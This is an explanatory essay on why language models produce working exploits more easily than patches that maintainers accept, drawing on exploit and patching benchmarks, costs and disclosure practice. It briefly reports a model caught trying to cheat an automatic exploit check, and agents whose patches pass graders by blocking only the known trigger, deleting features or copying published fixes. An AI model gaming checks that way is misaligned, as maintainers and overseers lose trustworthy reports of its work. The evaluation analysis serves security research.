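# Why language models produce working exploits more easily than patches that maintainers accept

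## Exploits, patches and the people who accept them

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on someone else's computer. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do such things. A patch is a change to a program's source code meant to remove the vulnerability. Specialists used to write nearly all exploits and patches by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now write both.

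The claim at issue is that a language model can produce a working exploit for a vulnerability more easily than a patch that the software's maintainers will accept. If that is right, the spread of these models will, at least for a time, increase attackers' abilities more than defenders'.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from Claude's maker, Anthropic, on a large search for flaws in important software, contrasts "the relative ease of finding vulnerabilities" with the difficulty of fixing them. This is easily confused with the claim that models produce working exploits more easily than acceptable patches, but finding a flaw is a different job from exploiting it. A long list of suspected flaws may contain few that anyone could exploit.

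### One flaw from discovery to installation

Suppose a small open-source library, whose code anyone may read and reuse, opens calendar files for thousands of other programs. Each file includes the length of the event's title. The library copies that many characters into memory without checking the length, so a file with a false length makes the program crash. Nobody has noticed the flaw in eight years.

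A security researcher runs a language model over the library, and the model lists thirty places where something might be wrong. Each is a *candidate report*, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet confirmed. For the calendar flaw, the model also writes a small file that crashes the library. That file is a *proof of concept*, an input or short program that triggers a vulnerability, often only by causing a crash. The researcher has paid for all of this work so far, and much of the money went to computing.

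The researcher then writes privately to the library's *maintainer*, who is responsible for the project's upkeep and has the authority to accept changes to it. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates such reports, names the people involved by role in its handbook, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. The finder discovers the flaw, the reporter passes it on, the vendor (here the maintainer) looks after the product, and the deployer has to install the fix. A coordinator is sometimes involved too, and one person can hold several of these roles.

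Most of the work then passes to the maintainer, who has to find out whether the report is true. That means running the proof of concept, tracing code that nobody may have opened for years, deciding whether an outsider could supply the file that triggers the flaw, and working out which versions are affected. At curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, this takes hours to days per report, according to its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. CERT/CC notes that when several organizations receive the same report, each may have to confirm it again.

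Many reports fail at this point. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reviews public figures on one Claude model's search of the Firefox browser. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities, so Firefox's developers had about five reports to read for each vulnerability. Some finders now take on part of this work. In its later open-source scans, Anthropic usually had an outside security firm reproduce each finding and reassess its severity before the maintainer heard about it.

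Once the flaw is confirmed, somebody writes a patch. For the calendar library, it might be a single line that compares the number in the file with the space available. This step may well take the least work, because Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once his team has confirmed a vulnerability. He also says that reports rarely contain a fix, so the maintainers write it. Anthropic gives an average of two weeks for the more serious flaws from its scans, though that is presumably elapsed time in busy projects rather than two weeks of programming.

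The patch's author submits it as a *pull request*, a proposed change for the project to review. Security fixes often go through a private version of the same process. Reviewers read the change and run the project's automatic tests. They look in particular for a *regression*, something that worked before the change and fails after it, but they may also object to the patch's design or the future upkeep it would need. If satisfied, the maintainer *merges* the patch, accepting it into the project's main code.

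Merging a patch protects almost nobody at first, because most users run released versions. The maintainer still has to publish a new release and often a *backport*, which is the fix adapted to an older version still in use. Projects sometimes miss a backport. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher who looks for released versions that lack a security fix already in the main code.

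Then the developers of those thousands of calendar programs have to adopt the new version of the library and ship their own updates, and the owners of the machines have to install them. Companies pay staff to test and install updates, but a home user has to restart the machine and may put that off for weeks. The library's maintainer controls none of this. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on users' machines.

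Much of the work between report and release is unpaid. *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source* (Gooding, 2024) reports that 60% of the 437 open-source maintainers surveyed by the software company Tidelift received no pay for the work. *Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior*, another account of the survey, reports that 24% maintain a project as part of a salaried job. The survey predates the flood of machine-written reports, and the load has since grown. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey in which the maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

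A company that fixes its own code has a much easier job, because it can budget for the hours and doesn't need a volunteer's consent. Anthropic says this is a large part of why its corporate customers patched faster than the open-source projects it sent reports to.

### Secrecy and deadlines

Until the researcher's message arrived, the calendar flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. A flaw becomes an *N-day* once it is publicly known but remains unpatched on some machines. N-days tend to be easier to attack because anyone can read the published patch and see which lines were at fault.

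That is the reason for *coordinated disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw privately and giving the maintainer time to fix it before publication. By long convention, finders publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out early. The deadline pressures slow vendors, and the delay after the patch gives users time to update.

Both periods are now under strain. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90 days with a target of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic also plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and to agree on a pace with any project due to receive many reports. Keeping a flaw secret may be less useful than it was. InfoQ's *AI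 Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy that AI can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit before the official announcement, so projects need to patch and release faster. The argument is about where things are heading and includes no measurement of how often this happens.

### Agents and graders

Most of the evidence about what models can do comes from tests of *agents*. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer) and seeing the results. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a typical patching test, in which the agent receives a description of the bug, a copy of the flawed code and sometimes a proof of concept. The agent reads and edits files, tries to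 build and run the program, reads the error messages and tries again, until it signals that it has finished or uses up its allotted steps. Then a *grader*, a program that automatically decides whether the attempt succeeded, usually checks whether the proof of concept still causes a crash and whether the project's old tests still pass. In an exploit test, the grader checks for the crash or the forbidden ability. This suits exploit writing rather well, because checking an exploit mostly means running it.

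Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such automatic graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but poor at nuance. Human experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. The scoring rule matters too. Because an agent's results vary between runs, a tester can truthfully publish different success rates for the same agent. For example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but will succeed in all three only about 42% of the time.

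### Two ladders of products

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder, "not a binary event." A simplified version has three rungs. The lowest is a crash, which shows that the flaw is real but may do no more harm than closing the program. The middle rung is a working exploit, which uses the flaw to gain an ability such as running commands. The highest is an *operational exploit*, which is reliable and discreet enough to use against real, defended targets.

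Agents find it much easier to crash a program than to take full control of it. In a May 2026 test, Lee and Brumley gave agents 41 already patched flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and left its normal protections switched on. The eight publicly available models routinely caused crashes, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, reached full control, and on a single flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not then open to the public, did so on 18 of the 41. A test that counted any crash as an exploit would have hidden most of that difference. A working exploit may still be of no use to a criminal. Pesoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Claude model produced two crude browser exploits in several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total. Both worked in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's security features, but Firefox's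 other defenses would have stopped them.

The defender's ladder starts with a patch that passes a test, continues with a merged patch and ends with an installed fix. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes all the available tests, and as *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, a plausible patch may still leave the flaw in place or add a new one. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a common way for this to happen, which it calls patching the exploit: the change blocks one route to the flaw and leaves the cause alone. In the calendar library, that would be a patch that rejects the researcher's file and still accepts other files with false numbers. (Defenders therefore have a use for exploits as well. An exploit that still works after the patch proves the patch inadequate, although one that fails does not prove the patch sound.)

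A patch can also do too much. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, where certain mixed inputs crashed a function called range(), which builds a list of values between two endpoints. They compare the developers' patch with a more defensive alternative. Both stop the crash and pass every test that existed beforehand, but the alternative also rejects some mixtures of numbers and text that PHP is supposed to accept, so programs that rely on them would break. Only a test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches, so a grader without that test would count both as successes.

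A fair comparison of attack and defense has to pair exploits and patches from similar levels on the two ladders. The claim that exploits are easier than patches means something different for each pair.

| Attacker's product | Defender's product | What "exploits are easier than patches" means |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Patch that passes a test | A model triggers a flaw more often than it writes a change that satisfies a grader |
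| Working exploit | Merged patch | A model gains a forbidden ability more often than it writes a change that a maintainer accepts |
| Operational exploit | Installed fix | Attackers get into defended machines before defenders get the fix onto them |

Comparing crashes with test-passing patches measures how skilled models are at tasks that a program can grade, while comparing operational exploits with installed fixes measures a race between organizations, in which models do only part of the work on either side. The claim at issue belongs to the middle row, which compares working exploits with merged patches. The match there is imperfect, because a merged patch needs another person's approval and a working exploit doesn't. That may be unfair to the patch, but it is a real difference between the two jobs, and probably a large part of what people mean when they say that attacking is easier. Comparisons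 should stay within a row, because crossing rows can make either side look easier regardless of what the models can do. Attack will look easy if crashes are compared with merged patches, and defense will look easy if operational exploits are compared with test-passing patches.

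## Why a working exploit is easy to check and needs no upkeep

A program can check an exploit without human help, because the exploit either gains the forbidden ability or it doesn't. In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, used this fact to argue that parts of hacking will soon depend more on money than on skilled people. He calls a task industrialized when an organization's output depends on how many tokens it can pay for. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token.)

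### Search and verification

For this to happen, Heelan says, an agent must be able to search for solutions on its own. It needs a place to work, suitable tools and enough competence to learn from its failures, so that more tokens cover more of the possible solutions. It also needs a fast, accurate way to verify its solution without human involvement. He considers exploit writing the ideal case because the attacker can install a copy of the target program, let the agent attack it, and check whether the attack achieves something the program is supposed to prevent.

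*Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, an essay from the Austrian university JKU, argues that if a model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, its proof of concept won't trigger anything, so the mistake wastes some computing but no reviewer's time. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that a working exploit also helps defenders, because attaching it to a report shows maintainers what the flaw can do and makes the report easier to confirm. He thinks exploit writing by AI otherwise favors attackers.

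Heelan tested his idea on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 had found a zero-day in it, so the models had no published exploit to copy. He then had agents running Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write exploits for that flaw in six scenarios with different protections and goals. The agents wrote over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

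Most of the challenges in Heelan's experiment took less than an hour, and a run of 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The hardest challenge took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50, though Heelan had four agents working in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150. He could solve harder challenges by using more tokens, and he ran out of budget before he found the limit of what the models could do. Heise's *AI and Security*, a German press report on the experiment, notes that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford to spend a thousand times as much.

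But QuickJS is a fairly easy target. Heelan says that the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex, and that nobody can be sure models will exploit them until somebody spends the tokens to try. The agents also relied on known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and found no general way to defeat any of them. The automatic check needed some care too, since Heelan caught one of the models trying to cheat, according to Heise.

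### What a reliable check is worth

With a reliable check, an attacker can live with a very low success rate. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, a hundred runs give a 63% chance of a working exploit and three hundred give 95%. The average cost of a success is the cost of one run divided by *p*, so at $15 a run each exploit would cost $1,500. Nearly all of that pays for computing, since the check throws away the failures and nobody has to read them. (Real runs aren't fully independent. If a flaw is impossible to exploit, the thousandth run will fail like the first.)

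Suppose the check wrongly passes 5% of the failures. A thousand runs would then yield about ten real successes and fifty false ones, and a person would have to sort through all sixty. If real successes were rarer, false ones would make up an even larger share.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that Anthropic built for agents that write patches. The tools run the usual two checks, which test whether the original flaw is gone and whether the patch has caused regressions. This feedback made the patches much better, but passing both checks shows only that a patch is plausible. The team can't guarantee that it is fit to merge, and advises maintainers to review it as closely as they would an outsider's patch. More computing can therefore produce a greater number of plausible patches, but a person still has to choose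 among them.

An exploit can be easy to check and still hard to write. *CyberBinGym* (November 2026) tested three agents, using GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on compiled programs without the source code. Software checked whether the agents had triggered the flaw and whether they had gained the forbidden ability. The agents triggered most of the flaws, but their success rates for exploits were 64 to 79 percentage points lower. Both checks were automatic, so the checking can't explain the gap. Automatic checking does let an attacker make up for a low success rate by paying for more runs.

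### Code that nobody else has to live with

A patch becomes part of a program that other people will read and change for years. It has to suit the project's style and work on every system the project supports, and a stranger should be able to repair it. An exploit can be ugly, slow and specific to one version of one program. Nobody reviews it or asks its author for support. Once it has worked, the attacker can delete it and the failed attempts.

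Attackers can tolerate failure more easily than defenders, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025). Attackers can easily rerun or adjust a failed attack, and an attack that fails on one system may work on another. Defenders have to be sure that a machine-written patch is right before they deploy it, which takes human work. Attackers can therefore use AI while it is still unreliable, and the paper predicts that they will gain more from it in the short term, though perhaps not in the long term. The paper doesn't discuss readable code or upkeep, so that part of the argument is based on the ordinary difference between code for a single use and code that other people depend on.

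Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, agrees that unreliability usually hurts defenders more. He gives the example of the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. A defender who has been through an outage like that will want to test any fix thoroughly, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Some attackers already seem to deal with unreliable models by running them repeatedly. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a commentary from May 2026, says that the North Korean hacking group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and validate proofs of concept. This shows that attackers find repetition worth trying, but not that they benefit more from AI than defenders do. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists cheap reruns among several supposed advantages for attackers,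 but argues that risk models alone can't settle which side benefits more. It calls for experiments that test both sides under comparable conditions, with realistic obstacles to deploying a patch.

### Exploit tests from March to September 2026

In March 2026, exploiting a major browser was still harder for models than fixing it. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two crude exploits for about $4,000, using flaws it had found itself. To count as a success, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine. The test environment lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from such flaws. Finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them," which gave defenders the advantage, but they thought the gap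 was unlikely to last long.

That changed about a month later, in April, when Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an outsider run commands on a machine, and they had a complete exploit by morning. At least in those cases, the model didn't need an expert to guide the search.

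*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports further results for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, the test of Chrome's V8 component, the model achieved a full takeover on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting runs in which the testing software urged it to keep going. According to a summary from Lee and Brumley's project, a typical takeover by Mythos Preview cost around $220. The cheapest by any model cost $14.

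A larger test, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets two hours for each flaw, and the basic version of the test turns off the usual protections. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, or 17% of the total, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Some of the flaws can't lead to a takeover, however. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports an estimate from the test's designers that 60–70% of the flaws can, which would raise Mythos Preview's success rate to a little over a quarter.

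In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview reached the goal through a flaw other than the assigned one. ExploitGym doesn't count these as successes because it measures skill at exploiting a given flaw, but they would be just as useful to an attacker. A maintainer who asked for a fix to one flaw and got a patch for another would still have the original problem.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. This result may be unusually close to a real attack, because a smart contract should behave much the same in a faithful simulation as on the blockchain.

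Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence in June, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on tests that mostly measure exploit writing, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was less sure that the model had become much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also started to spend far more on looking for them.

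More models followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on the Firefox test, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that its new model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to the public version, which refuses to write proofs of concept.

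A perfect score on old flaws may partly reflect what a model read about them in training. To reduce this problem, OpenAI assembled a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the older flaws. The newer flaws may be harder, and 20 is a small number, but a drop of that size is a good reason to distrust scores on old flaws as a measure of what a model could do with a new one. Even so, Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol on flaws that neither is likely to have studied.

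### Inside a live network

Heelan qualifies his argument by noting that industrialization is easiest when the agent can find its solution offline and then use it on the real target. Exploit writing usually allows this, but breaking into a particular network, moving between its machines, keeping access and taking data out all require the agent to do some of its searching in the network itself. The defenders may notice a wrong move and remove the agent, and the attacker may lose the whole operation.

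More attempts can only help an attacker working on their own copy of a program, whereas inside a network each action adds to the risk of detection. If each action carried a 2% chance of detection, an agent would have only a 36% chance of going unnoticed after 50 actions.

Heelan suggests tracking progress by whether companies automate the work of engineers who keep large online services running. These engineers can't experiment freely either, since one wrong command might delete a live database. In January he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If general-purpose models could do it, he argues, they could probably also operate inside an adversary's network.

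Models have since made progress on simulated networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which twice raised its estimate of how fast these abilities are growing. On one of the institute's two simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI, and no other model completed it. The testers could start again after each of the seven failures, which an attacker on a real company's network might not be able to do.

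Heelan's condition hardly matters to some attackers. Chauvin expects intrusions by AI to remain a problem for longer than exploit writing, because many small organizations with weak defenses have been safe only because attackers had better uses for their time. A criminal with thousands of such targets can tolerate failing to break into most of them, but a spy may need to get into one particular ministry. The condition therefore protects important, well-watched networks more than others.

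### What an operational exploit needs

An exploit that passes a test may still be too unreliable, too easy to detect or too poorly matched to its target for a real attack. ExploitGym, for instance, gives the model the exact program to attack, whereas a real attacker may first have to find out which version the victim runs and what protections it has.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, comes closer to real conditions. Its 226 challenges used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest tier. One success was an exploit for a common browser's JavaScript component. The test had disabled the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would normally need a second exploit to escape.

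Stealth seems to be improving more slowly. In a separate set of smaller tasks, Irregular found that average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100% between the two models, while success at evasion barely changed, at 51% and 52%. This is one company's comparison of two models, but it fits Heelan's argument, since an attacker can't easily rehearse against an alert defender whose methods are unknown.

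The evidence on the best-protected targets is mixed. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, the same model used previously unknown flaws to take over a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. The results may differ because the companies used different targets or meant different things by "hardened," or because the experts helped the model. Even so, strong protections may not keep models out for long.

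Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit. Cheng and colleagues say that stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell. Lohn accepts that attackers can tolerate more failures but warns that a failed attack may reveal their intentions, equipment or abilities. Unmitigated Risk notes that a misconfiguration hindered criminals who had used AI to build a zero-day exploit. But models can sometimes write reliable exploits. For one V8 flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time, Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

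An attacker who wants to keep an exploit working for months has to test it against new versions of the target and repair it when it fails, much like maintaining software. Modern attacks often need several exploits in a row, and the security training site PentesterLab (2026) argued in March that defenders can stop the whole attack by breaking one of them. In July, PentesterLab (2026) added that projects which improve their code every week regularly break attackers' exploit chains, even when the developers don't know the chains exist.

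This weakens the claim that exploits need no upkeep, but mostly for attackers who want lasting access to well-maintained targets. Someone who needs an exploit to work only once can ignore it. An attacker who does have to repair an exploit can still check the result by running it, and needs nobody's approval. If a model can write a replacement for a few hundred dollars, replacing the exploit may be cheaper than maintaining it.

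Maintaining an exploit doesn't help once the flaw is gone. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, writes that a patch can deny a flaw to attackers forever. The old exploit then works only on machines whose owners haven't installed the patch, and to attack other machines, the attacker has to search for another flaw. Maintainers do more work for each patch, but if the patch is correct, they have to fix that flaw only once.

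## Exploiting and patching compared on automatically graded tests

Two tests from 2025 provide the strongest evidence against the claim that language models produce exploits more easily than patches. Both had agents exploit and patch the same flaws, and on both the best patching score was well above the best exploiting score.

### SEC-bench

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 known vulnerabilities from 29 open-source projects in C and C++, languages that make it easy for a program to read or write the wrong part of memory. For each vulnerability, the agent had to write a proof of concept, given a description of the vulnerability, a crash report and the code. In a separate task, it had to write a patch, given the description, the code and a working proof of concept.

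The grader used a sanitizer, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors and reports their type and location. A proof of concept succeeded if the sanitizer reported the right type of error in the expected location. A patch succeeded if the program still compiled and the supplied proof of concept no longer triggered the report.

Lee and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all 200 flaws, using three agent programs, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider. The best results were 18.0% for proofs of concept and 34.0% for patches. On a subset of 80 flaws they also tried GPT-4o and o3-mini, which made nine combinations of model and agent program. All nine produced more passing patches than proofs of concept, so the advantage for patches doesn't depend on one particular combination.

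This test compares a crash with a patch that passes a test, the lowest level on each side, but the two tasks weren't equally demanding. The patching agent was given the crash that the other agent had to produce. The grader also ran none of the project's own tests, so a patch that deleted the flawed feature would have passed. Lee and colleagues knew about this danger and inspected their reference patches by hand to exclude any that simply removed the vulnerable code, but the grader didn't check the agents' patches for this.

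These scores are now out of date. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's patching tasks, which had grown to 300 by then, for at most $5 each. It didn't ask the agents for proofs of concept, so there is no comparable update to the 18.0%. The exploit tests of 2026 can't provide one, because they used other flaws and most of them required more than a crash. But the agents in *CyberBinGym* triggered most of their assigned flaws without seeing the source code, which suggests that scores for proofs of concept have also risen a great deal.

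### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 vulnerabilities in 25 software systems. Companies and projects had paid between $10 and $30,485 for the report of each one. One was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another organization's project because the code never checked who owned it.

For the exploit task, an agent received a written report of the flaw, any logins it needed, and a verifier, which is a program that checks for a specific result, such as the deletion of a certain project in Lunary's case. The exploit had to succeed on the flawed version and fail on the patched one. For the patch task, an agent received the details of the flaw and access to the running system. Its patch had to defeat an exploit that Zhang and colleagues had written, while the project's tests and some health checks on the server and database continued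 to pass. One successful patch for Lunary added just one condition to an existing line.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. Three were commercial coding products, and five were simpler custom agents that worked by running shell commands.

| Agent | Exploits | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
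| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The coding products were far better at patching than at exploiting, but three of the five custom agents were slightly better at exploiting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched more than it exploited inside Claude Code but did the reverse in the custom agent, where it ran in extended-thinking mode. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws in a coding product and 35% in the custom agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help an agent write patches but do little for exploits. If so, much of patching's lead on this test came from companies building products for programmers, and equally good tools for writing exploits might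 reduce it.

Refusals may explain a little more of the gap. The two Codex agents refused to continue in 14.1% and 11.2% of cases, which could have reduced the number of exploits they produced. But Claude Code never refused, and it was also much better at patching than at exploiting.

BountyBench also holds exploits and patches to different standards. An exploit had to gain a forbidden ability, while a patch only had to pass tests, so the comparison favors the defender. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-written exploits and checks were limited and may have let some faulty patches pass.

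### One input or every input

Models can do better at patching than at exploiting on these tests because a patch can pass without being correct. An exploit needs one input that works, while a patch usually passes if it stops one known input from working. A correct patch must stop every input that could reach the flaw and leave every legitimate input working as before, and no grader can try them all.

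When only one input matters, patching is usually easier than writing a proof of concept. A proof of concept has to satisfy the conditions at every step in the chain that leads to a crash. A patch can break that chain at any step, and the crash report shows the agent where the chain ends. Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores for proofs of concept largely to the need to get individual bytes right, which the models of early 2025 did badly.

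Suppose the calendar library has room for 256 characters of an event's title, and the researcher's file lists the title's length as 5,000 characters. An agent might write any of three patches. The first rejects every file that lists a title longer than 4,000 characters. The second stops the library from reading titles. The third compares the listed length with the 256 characters available. The project's old tests check only that events appear on the right dates.

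| Patch | Researcher's file, claiming 5,000 | Another false file, claiming 300 | Ordinary file | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject claims over 4,000 | No crash | Crash | Works | Pass |
| Stop reading titles | No crash | No crash | Event has no title | Pass |
| Compare the claim with the space | No crash | No crash | Works | Pass |

The first patch leaves the cause in place, and the second removes a feature that thousands of programs use. A grader could tell them from the third only if somebody had thought to include both the second false file and a test that checks titles.

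Real agents make both mistakes. In 81% of its SEC-bench patches, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were running when the program failed. That is often the right place, but for 92 of the flaws the developers' fix was somewhere else, and in 64% of those cases the agent still changed a function on the stack and passed. In the network-analysis tool nDPI, an agent called Buttercup prevented a memory error by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

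### Harder tests for patches

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch such patches. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In each task, the root cause is outside the crash stack, so an agent can't find it just by reading the crash report. To make it harder for models to copy fixes they had seen in training, the team moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. Copying was a concern because, on SEC-bench, about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents were nearly identical to the developers' published fix.

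After the usual check, each patch had to pass two more. The first used fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps the ones that cause a crash. Fuzzing typically produced several dozen variants of the known trigger, and the patch had to prevent all of them from crashing the program. For the second, the team ran harmless inputs through the agent's patched program and a correctly patched one, and required the same output from both. The agent's version also had to pass the project's tests.

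Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the known trigger in 97.2% of the tasks and passed every test in 59.2%. The averages for all 11 agents were 83.1% and 45.3%, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent. About half of Codex's 81 rejected patches added a check near the crash that other inputs could bypass. Most of the agents' failures on harmless inputs came from wrong output or broken project tests. Few patches introduced new memory errors.

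The usual check, whether a patch stops the known trigger, ranked the agents wrongly. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the known triggers and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped 77.9%, but the Gemini agent solved slightly more tasks.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gain beyond $15. By then almost no run was reaching the limit, presumably because the agents had satisfied the only checks they could run and had no reason to continue. Heelan's exploit agents benefited from extra tokens because their check measured what an attacker wants.

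PatchBench selects difficult flaws, so its scores probably understate how well agents would do on ordinary ones. Its stricter check also needs a correct patch for comparison. A maintainer fixing a new flaw has no such patch and can only compare the program before and after the change, which can't show whether a change in behavior was intended. Even with a correct patch, the check missed some incomplete fixes. The team's manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed everything left part of the root cause in place.

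Le and colleagues found a similar gap on a more varied set of 112 flaws in C, C++, Go and Rust. Their stricter check was the set of tests that the original developers had added along with their fix. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the known trigger for 90.2% of the flaws and passed the developers' tests for 60.7%. The projects' older tests were little use for telling good patches from bad, since 94.6% of the patches passed them. (The developers' tests may sometimes be too strict, because a sound patch could fail by making a different design choice.)

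Le and colleagues also compared Opus 4.7 with its predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4.0 had stopped the trigger for 77.7% of the flaws and passed the developers' tests for 43.8%. With Opus 4.7, the first share rose by about 12 percentage points and the second by 17. Newer models are therefore getting better at correcting flaws as well as hiding crashes, though about a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the trigger still failed the developers' tests.

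Giving an agent the trigger can make its score more misleading. On the 62 flaws in Go programs, Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 only a description at first, then added a readable program that triggered the flaw. Its success rate at stopping the trigger rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but its success rate on the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

Graders can also reject correct patches. One agent fixed a flaw correctly and improved the project's tests, but its edits conflicted with the developers' new tests, so the grader recorded a failure. In other runs, agents with web access found the published fix and copied it. Small differences between reported patching scores therefore mean little unless the testers explain how they prevented both problems.

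*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines flaws in applications that trust text written by a language model. On average, 72.3% of the patches that agents wrote for these flaws passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, so a grader that ran just one kind of test would have accepted many of them.

### PatchAgent and expert review

The creators of PatchAgent, an academic repair agent, assembled 178 flaws from 30 C and C++ projects to test it. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) reran it on those flaws with GPT-5.2 in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*. Its patches stopped the known trigger and passed the project's tests for 154 flaws (87%). Twelve hours of fuzzing per flaw then produced inputs that defeated 26 of those patches, leaving 128.

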